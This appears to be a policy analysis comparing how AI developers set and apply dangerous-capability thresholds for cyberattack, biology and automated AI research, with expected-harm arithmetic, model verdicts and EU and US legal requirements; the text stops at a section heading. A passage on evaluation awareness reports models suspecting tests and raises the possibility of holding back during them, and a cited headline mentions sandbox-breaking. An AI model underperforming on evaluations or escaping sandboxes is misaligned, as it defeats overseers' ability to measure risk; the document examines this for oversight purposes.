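Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to compare developers' misuse thresholds. For each route of attack, they multiply attempts, chance of success and damage per success in a world with AI, subtract the same product without AI, and add up the results. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor that reflects how widely the developer releases the model:

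harm under a given release = exposure × added harm under public access

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. It is 2 when the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. When only vetted customers have access, it ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who are better at posing as legitimate users.

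For cyberattack, they start from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide that amount among ten routes. They then assume how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would prompt on each route, and how many of those would succeed. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts and $10,000 of damage per success:

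80,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

| Routes | Added harm a year under public access |
|---|---|
| Password phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened organizations, software suppliers and infrastructure | $0.25 billion |
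| Total | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare this total with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's AI safety law. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5% of what it would be under public access. They present this as a target for auditors, and they don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

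Most of the inputs are their own assumptions. They chose the figures for the ten routes to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. The $500 billion has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the added harm rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the permitted exposure falls from about 7% to 0.7%. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion throughout the range. But this check varies only the $500 billion figure. If the model prompted one-seventieth as many extra attempts on every route, the total would be below $1 billion.

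The total could also be too low because the calculation counts only the extra attempts, whereas the method compares all attacks with and without AI. If the model also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, the total would rise by another $16 billion.

The calculation also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. This matters most for phishing, email fraud and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defences are most mature. Even if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the routes in the table's first two rows, $30.7 billion would remain.

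The comparison with $1 billion is loose because the legal test concerns single incidents and the $67.9 billion is an annual total. Only two of the ten routes, disrupting critical infrastructure and compromising systems on a national scale, cause more than $1 billion of damage per successful attack. Together they add about $10 million a year in expected damage, equivalent to one extra successful attack roughly every 380 years. On these assumptions, a model could add 68 times the reference figure in annual damage through small crimes while adding very little risk of the single large incidents the law describes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion as an order of magnitude.

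### Bayesian networks as an alternative

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed a different way to set cyber thresholds, using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, each with several possible states and a probability for each state. The links show how the state of one variable changes the probabilities of another. When evaluators enter new evidence, such as a test result, the software recalculates the probabilities across the network. Evaluators can also work backwards from a bad outcome to find its most likely causes.

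In their phishing example, the variables include how well a model writes and how well email filters work, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Better filters could offset better writing. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in AI-generated messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. If an ordinary filter stopped 80% of both kinds, using AI would raise the attacker's success rate from 2.4% to 10.8%. But in the same experiment, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If a filter did as well in practice, the success rate would fall to about 1.5%, lower than before attackers had AI. Real filters may do much worse, since attackers adapt.

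A network can also represent links between attacks. A stolen password may be the first step in a ransomware attack, so adding their harms separately may count some harm twice. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a more mature model should use an attack tree or causal graph.

However, Jackson and colleagues have not built a full working network or proposed a definitive threshold. They criticize developers for vague wording, but their own sample threshold includes the phrase "rapid or dramatic shift". They expect gathering the data to take the most work, and the network's structure would need regular review as attacks changed. Two companies could also build different networks and reach different results from the same evidence. A network seems more useful for deciding where to set a threshold than for checking whether a model has crossed it, because checking requires a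 test that an auditor can repeat.

### A cyber floor that one success can trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose such a test as a common minimum for every company, though each could set stricter thresholds. The model tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero.

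To keep this from turning on one lucky run, they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which true success rates are compatible with a set of results. The floor fires when the interval's lower bound is above zero. But with one success in *n* trials, the lower bound of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success, the interval's lower bound is about 0.25% for ten trials and 0.0025% for a thousand, and it stays above zero however many trials fail. With no successes, it is zero. Requiring a lower bound above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, so the interval doesn't guard against a single lucky run.

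A one-success rule is still defensible because, unless the test is faulty, a model that completes the attack once has shown that it can. But a company that runs more trials is more likely to trigger the floor. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues say that the number of trials must be fixed in advance, but they don't specify it.

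Requiring the lower bound to exceed a positive rate would guard against a lucky run. If it had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten trials. GPT-5.5, which completed the attack twice in ten trials, would fall below the floor, while Mythos Preview, with six completions, would be above it. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because they would have to justify any other value. But they would also have to justify the number of trials, which affects how strict the floor is.

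The fixed token budget improves on developers' own cyber thresholds, which don't specify one. Success in this simulation rises steadily with the budget, and researchers have not found a level where it stops rising.

The harm calculation doesn't justify setting the floor at the first completed attack. With the other assumptions unchanged, a model that never completed the simulation would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm. Anterola and colleagues say that the floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Their reason for it is that no model before 2026 completed the attack. That makes the first completion a clear milestone, but it doesn't show that the risk becomes intolerable at that point.

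They would add higher floors for finding vulnerabilities autonomously and for breaking into hardened targets. They name a benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not the score at which a model would reach that floor. The higher floors matter more now that OpenAI has placed Astra at Critical, because the lowest one may no longer distinguish between the leading models.

### Why biology has a specification but no floor

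For biology, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties and divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In an invented example with four stages, suppose the chances are 40% for planning and 10% for each of three practical stages:

0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004

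If a model doubles the chance of success at the planning stage from 40% to 80%, the overall chance also doubles, from 4 to 8 in 10,000. Better planning alone could therefore be enough to reach a floor based on a ratio, even though the practical stages still prevent nearly every attempt.

They therefore specify a floor for the lower tier that would look for uplift at the practical stages. It would fire if a simulation based on expert estimates showed uplift above a preset ratio, such as twofold, "at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios". They could not put the floor into use because three things are missing:

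- **A suitable test.** No existing one covers every stage, remains difficult for the best models and has wide acceptance among researchers. Models have nearly reached the maximum score on some planning tests, which say little about practical work. Anthropic's trials with experts cover more stages, but other groups can't repeat them.
- **Expert estimates for each stage.** Nobody has published a full set that starts from a stated baseline and that several companies accept.
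- **A record of real attacks.** Breach reports can expose a bad estimate of cyber risk. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't check their estimates of attempts, success or casualties in the same way.

Even with these inputs, the trigger would need clearer wording. Read literally, "at the 90th percentile" means that the floor is crossed if at least one in ten simulations shows more than twofold uplift. Greater uncertainty would then usually make the floor easier to cross. But Anterola and colleagues also describe the decisive condition as statistically significant uplift, which is harder to show when uncertainty is greater.

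A group led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates, with SaferAI leading the risk modelling. Until it has results, there is no casualty figure for biology to set beside the dollar figure for cyberattack, so the comparison between dangers that Koessler and colleagues wanted is not yet possible.

Physical and practical barriers may not keep the overall chance of success low for long. Better laboratory automation and design tools could raise the odds at several stages at once. Some stages also have more than one route, so a person who fails with one can try another. If two independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, there would be a 19% chance that at least one worked.

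### Fivefold progress for three months

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues look for a condition that fits the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They propose a minimum of progress at five times the previous trend for at least three months. They don't use expected harm here because the danger has no precedent and no single path to harm.

They link this to Anthropic's twofold threshold by counting the progress made beyond what the trend would have produced:

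extra progress = (speed − 1) × duration

A year at double speed adds (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of progress, and three months at five times normal speed also adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months.

The match depends on reading OpenAI's "several months" as three. If the phrase means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 extra months of progress. The match also holds only if progress in 2024, OpenAI's baseline year, was as fast as in the period Anthropic uses for comparison.

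The thresholds are not equivalent, even though they represent equal extra progress. A company that progressed at five times the trend for three months and then at the normal rate for nine would make 15 + 9 = 24 months of progress in a year, which meets Anthropic's twofold condition if automation was the cause. A company that stayed at twice the trend would never reach the proposed floor. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, after METR had estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, but the proposed floor would not have been reached. The floor is low enough for all three companies to accept, but it would take effect too late to add anything to Anthropic's policy.

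Anterola and colleagues propose measuring speed with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They divide the gain between two of a company's leading models by the time between their releases, then compare the result with a fixed earlier trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4.

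Outsiders can check this fairly easily, but a company could lower the result by delaying a release. The measure is also late, like OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both require that AI caused the acceleration, and the measure doesn't show whether it did. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause. That is a reasonable argument for a new threshold, but their aim was to find what the existing ones share.

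### Whether their readings still hold

Anterola and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, but some of the framework versions they quote were already out of date.

| Their reading | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has no cyber threshold | True of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026), but its Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) has two cyber tiers |
| CB-1, OpenAI's High and CBRN uplift level 1 have the same general meaning | Still reasonable for CB-1 and High; Google DeepMind's threshold also requires added expected harm |
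| CB-2 covers significant help towards a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 | Out of date since version 3.3 (26 May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind has one level for weapons | Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) adds a lower one |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber tier has no counterpart at Anthropic | Anthropic's compliance document has a tier for fully autonomous operations |
| Anthropic's research threshold requires doubled progress | Still true, but version 3.4 also compares progress with the fastest extended rate seen without significant help from AI |

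The proposed numbers include no floor for the upper biological tier, so the old wording of CB-2 doesn't affect them. The wording does affect what researchers would need to model to set such a floor. Under the current wording, they would have to estimate how often a well-funded team fails because it lacks a world-leading specialist, and how often an AI model could fill that gap.

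## Whether similar models receive similar verdicts

Two developers can reach opposite verdicts on equally able models because their thresholds or tests differ, or because they place the burden of proof differently. One may treat a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution, while the other waits for evidence that it has.

### Cases in which only one thing changed

Comparisons between companies tend to mix these reasons together. The effect of each is easier to see when a single company changed one thing and kept the rest roughly constant.

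Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows how wording affects verdicts. Many models met the early-2026 version, read literally, before Anthropic rewrote it in May. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that its most capable model so far fell short of the new version. Because the threshold had changed, this model received a milder verdict than weaker models would have received under the old wording.

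OpenAI's biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how testing can affect a model's score. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but refuses fewer questions. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both raw scores are below 80%, which OpenAI treats as an indicative mark for High. However, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide knowledge, and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on that measure.

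With OpenAI's adjustment for refusals, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High mark on three of four tests. A developer that counted refusals as failures would have put the same model below the mark. OpenAI's adjustment can overstate a model's ability, since a model can refuse a question it couldn't have answered, but it errs towards caution.

Astra is the best example of how the burden of proof matters. OpenAI treated it as possibly Critical from 7 August 2026 and firmly rated it Critical on 1 September, after more testing but under the same threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, its stricter controls would have started 25 days later.

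The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose one developer acts only when it is at least 90% sure that a model is over a threshold, and another acts unless it is at least 90% sure that the model is below. Given the same evidence, they would reach opposite verdicts when the chance of the model being over the threshold was between 10% and 90%, and agree otherwise. Anthropic's recent verdict on automated research fell in that range. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that 32 of 100 statistical refits put the company's progress at or above the twofold mark, yet Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold.

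Models are also getting better at noticing tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. OpenAI and Google have seen similar signs in their latest models. If a model holds back during a test, a developer that waits for proof of danger will miss the danger, while a developer that has to rule danger out has more reason to distrust a low score.

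### How alike the models are

Different verdicts are evidence of different rules only if the models are similarly capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough comparison. thezvi thinks that on Anthropic's version of the index, a five-point gap roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a given task, and Mythos 5.2 is almost five points ahead of Mythos 5.1, which was released ten weeks earlier. The doubling can hold only for hard tasks, because a model that already succeeds 60% of the time can't double its success rate.

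The index measures general ability, which is a poor guide to any one danger. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an OpenAI test based on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. Since hacking and biology skills can improve by such different amounts, two models with equal index scores could still differ a great deal in either.

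The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' hacking ability directly, with the companies' cyber safeguards off. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

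These results match OpenAI's own verdicts. The institute found a large gap in ability between the two Astra models, which OpenAI rated Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated only High. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a setup error that weakens this evidence. The error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though not login credentials. The reported runs also include no model from Anthropic or Google, so they can't show whether those companies would have set the threshold in the same place.

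### Biology: from precaution to firm verdicts

The table lists the main biological and chemical verdicts since May 2025. Direct quotations come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, GPT-5 card and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and from Anthropic's September card. Google's statements are quoted secondhand from thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, and OpenAI's statements on GPT-6.2 from thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Entries without quotation marks are paraphrases.

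| Date | Model | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 levels of uplift | Precautionary |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | "decided to treat this launch as High capability" | Precautionary |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | High; "chosen to take a precautionary approach" | Precautionary |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN uplift level 1 not reached | Below |
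| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | "treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" | Not clear from the wording |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "has CB-1 capabilities" but "falls short of the CB-2 threshold" | Over the lower tier, below the upper |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" CBRN uplift level 1 | Precautionary |
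| 9 November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not reached | Below the upper tier |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Both meet "the High threshold for Biological and Chemical capabilities" | Over the lower tier |

Every 2025 verdict in the table that put a model over a threshold was precautionary. After the long series of tests described in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still could not rule out the relevant uplift, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and compared its decision with the one on ChatGPT agent.

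The doubt was reasonable. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, didn't settle the question either. Counting these verdicts as findings that three models could help novices build weapons would overstate the evidence.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published a few months later, placed the model below Google's threshold, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already placed models above their lower tiers. Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so its evaluators could accept that the model gave some help and still place it below. The different verdict therefore does not necessarily mean that Gemini 3 Pro was less capable.

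By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped relying on precaution for the lower tier. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, explaining in the card that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "significantly help" and also requires help with deploying the weapon. The card's wording is closer than the policy's to OpenAI's High threshold, which suggests that the two companies apply their lower tiers even more similarly than their frameworks imply.

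Google's verdict on Argon is harder to compare. Google "cannot rule out" that Argon is approaching a threshold, whereas OpenAI used similar wording about Astra reaching one. A model can approach a threshold and remain below it. Google still put extra mitigations in place, so in practice it treated Argon with similar caution without saying that the model might already have reached the threshold.

### The upper tier in biology

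Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has judged that a model crosses the threshold for its upper biological tier, but both verdicts are less certain than those on the lower tier. Anthropic holds its 2026 judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls below its upper tier, CB-2, "with some uncertainty". That uncertainty was not enough to change the verdict, whereas in 2025 Anthropic's uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 was enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

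Anthropic may have been more confident the second time, since "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of error. Anthropic has not published a figure. The verdict also had less practical effect, because Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5.

Its evidence on Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for demanding projects. In a project on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. thezvi agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have changed it.

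OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biology, and the company also ran the exploratory tests that Turner describes. thezvi reports slight regressions on the tests for High and a small net gain on those for Critical. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical but isn't sure. Anthropic asked how much a model adds to experts' work, while OpenAI asked mostly what the model can do itself, so the same "not reached" verdict means something somewhat different for each company.

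SecureBio has worked on both companies' models, so it could help make the verdicts comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a SecureBio test among those for Anthropic's upper tier. But a shared tester still has to keep the conditions constant. On 30 October OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because the model had been able to search the web, unlike the models it was compared with.

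xAI and Meta are absent from the table. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company describes safeguards that make the model refuse requests likely to lower the barriers to weapons. This fits xAI's framework, which has no threshold of dangerous ability on which to give a verdict. Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, and its newest models still need the same comparison.

### Cyber in April 2026

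By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was routinely rating its new models High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. GPT-5.5 received the same rating in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, did better than GPT-5.5 on the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold.

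The test is only weak evidence of a capability gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed two of ten. If two equally able models completed eight of twenty runs between them, the split would be at least that uneven about 17% of the time. Other accounts report three completions for GPT-5.5, which raises that probability to 37%.

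It is unclear why the accounts differ, but separate sets of runs could easily produce both numbers. A model with a true success rate of 25% would complete exactly two of ten runs about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25% of the time. Either way, these results don't suggest that Mythos Preview was the less dangerous model.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, offering it through Project Glasswing, a programme for organizations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company upgraded the programme to Mythos 5 in June, in collaboration with the US government. It released the same underlying model to everyone under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously enough that they would also catch some harmless requests, and expected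 them to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

OpenAI's High tier requires safeguards before release but doesn't require a company to keep the model from the public. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview without a threshold that required it to, and so went further than OpenAI's High tier would have required. The drawback is that these restrictions were discretionary, so Anthropic could have released the model to everyone without revising or defending a verdict under its main policy.

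### Cyber in the autumn of 2026

On 1 September, the day OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote that these models had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released, so it chose a "wider safety margin" for its classifiers. But it gave no verdict under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Model | Verdict on cyber ability | Access |
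|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Most advanced hacking abilities limited |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Fable for everyone, with safeguards; Mythos for vetted users |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | General, with safeguards |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" Cyber uplift level 1 | Google's products, with mitigations |
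| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Critical | Approved life-science organizations |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Tier 2 of the compliance framework not reached | As for 5.1 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Paying users, with tighter refusals |

The cyber tiers in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework are the closest comparison to OpenAI's. thezvi reports that Anthropic "continues to claim" that its models have not triggered Tier 2, which he quotes as covering a model that can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence".

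On a plain reading, a model must meet every part of that description to reach Anthropic's Tier 2. A model that met only OpenAI's exploit condition would reach OpenAI's Critical tier but fall below Tier 2. The two companies could therefore give equally dangerous models different verdicts, even if each applied its own thresholds correctly.

It is unclear how close the models are. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, but this doesn't show that it can exploit them. On ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests exploits, it solved 341 of 869 problems, though some of the 869 have no solution. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results in scans of Firefox. These results make it plausible that Mythos 5.2 would meet OpenAI's exploit condition, but none of them covers the "many" critical systems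 that the condition requires.

Conversely, it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra would reach Anthropic's Tier 2. The UK institute saw it form and test its own hypotheses while breaking into a network without help. But the tier's "adaptive persistence" presumably means keeping a foothold while defenders try to remove it. The institute lists avoiding or outpacing an active security team among the barriers a real attacker would still face, so Zero Energy provides little evidence on that part of the tier.

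OpenAI also interprets its own Critical threshold fairly broadly. It wrote in GPT-5.6's card that the models fell short of Critical because they could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Infobae reports that in GPT-6.2's case, no model managed to attack a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI still rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical. It evidently counts a target as hardened even if it isn't fully protected, and a company with a stricter interpretation could have rated the models High.

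### Opus 5.5 and Argon

Claude Opus 5.5 shows how little a product's access rules reveal about its ability. It rediscovered 81.3% of the published flaws with its safeguards off. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives Mythos 5.2 a lead of 14.4% over Mythos 5.1 on the same test, which implies a score for Mythos 5.1 of

89.6% ÷ 1.144 ≈ 78.3%

Opus 5.5, which anyone can use with safeguards, was thus slightly better at this task than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users. Anthropic says in a footnote that Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 performed about equally in its other evaluations of this ability. It placed Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2, so placing Opus 5.5 above Tier 2 would have been hard to justify.

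Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the capability threshold, according to a copy of Google's text in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google could no longer rule out that the model was approaching the capability threshold. That is still far from a Critical rating. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in capability, since thezvi calls Argon a substantial advance for Google but wouldn't choose it over the latest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google also has no higher cyber tier, so it could not have given Argon a verdict equivalent to Critical however capable the model was.

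### Critical models on general sale

OpenAI's November verdicts changed what the public can learn from a Critical rating. In September, the company had one Critical model. Eleven weeks later, it gave that rating even to GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model for everyday work. Sol ran code of its choice in 50.5% of attempts on the Chrome test, almost as often as GPT-6.2 Astra and much more often than the first Critical model.

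PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that OpenAI put models with abilities comparable to its most capable hacking model on general sale two weeks after offering that model only to vetted security teams. The models are comparable in ability more than in access, because OpenAI tightened the default refusals in GPT-6.2 so much that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Anthropic similarly restricts Fable 5.2, which blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses). The two companies' products have similar restrictions even though one company calls its models Critical and the other says its models have not reached its upper tier.

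SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external biological filters off, rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening, the checks suppliers run to catch orders for dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, but the episode shows that the safety of a general release can depend heavily on one layer of protection, which could fail.

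### Which reason explains which difference

| Verdicts compared | Most likely reason | What would test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 2025: Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 over, Gemini 3 Pro below | Burden of proof and thresholds together | Google's estimate of the chance that Gemini 3 Pro was over |
| Cyber, April 2026: GPT-5.5 High, Mythos Preview without a verdict under Anthropic's main policy | Thresholds | Nothing further, because the policy had no cyber threshold |
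| Cyber, autumn 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2 | Thresholds | Zero Energy results for Mythos 5.2, and a version of the test with active defenders |
| Cyber, autumn 2026: GPT-6 Astra Critical, Argon possibly approaching level 1 | Thresholds, and perhaps a real gap in ability | Results for both models on the same hacking test |

Verdicts on cyber capabilities differ mostly because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google define their thresholds in incompatible ways. The burden of proof mattered more in biology in 2025, when the evidence was thin. It matters less now that Anthropic and OpenAI both judge that their best models have crossed the lower threshold. It will probably matter again at the upper threshold, where neither company has said how much doubt would change its verdict.

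Different tests are not the main reason in any row, but that may be because their effect is the hardest to see from outside. Anyone can compare two published thresholds, or infer something about the burden of proof from a phrase such as "cannot rule out", but an outsider could isolate the effect of testing only if two companies ran each other's tests. The GPT-Rosalind-6 results suggest that the effect could be large, since a single decision about how to score refusals moved one model from below OpenAI's mark to above it.

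## What EU, California and New York law require of thresholds

Three legal texts now deal with capability thresholds, but none sets the level of ability at which a developer must act, so two companies can both comply and still set different thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, binds large developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

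| | EU Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Law | Law from January 2027 |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | A published description of how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds | The same, "in detail" |
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and some crimes that a model commits unsupervised; escape from control | As in California |
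| Level of harm | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | As in California |
| Who chooses the capability level | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### Measurable tiers in the EU

Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign the Code to define tiers for each systemic risk, the AI Act's term for a large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Companies must base these tiers on what a model can do, and may also consider its tendencies or risk estimates. For some risks they can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four in the table. Measure 4.2 allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

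A threshold can probably be "measurable" without being numerical, because the Code lets companies express their risk estimates as qualitative scores such as "moderate" or "critical". A tier like OpenAI's High, which relies on the word "meaningful" but comes with tests, would therefore probably qualify. METR's (2025) sample framework, based mainly on the Code, includes example tiers, but METR notes that the Code does not prescribe their wording.

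CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, which it says stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because a company can update its framework if it records how and why in a changelog and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Under these rules, Anthropic could probably still have rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, as it did in May 2026, provided that it explained the change.

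The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around. The margin pushes companies towards caution, but each company chooses how wide to make it. For example, if a tier starts at a score of 60% on a test and a model scores 55%, a company with a ten-point margin would treat the model as over the threshold, but a company with a three-point margin would not.

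One baseline in the Code moves as open-weight models improve. Companies don't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A moving baseline is easier to defend here than in deciding whether a model is dangerous, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anybody can download.

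Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so it has to show that it complies with the AI Act in another way. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 4.1, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Its own framework doesn't fit the chapter well. The Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes xAI's argument that the expected benefits of a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", but Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to find the risks themselves acceptable before it proceeds and doesn't mention benefits.

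### Published thresholds in California and New York

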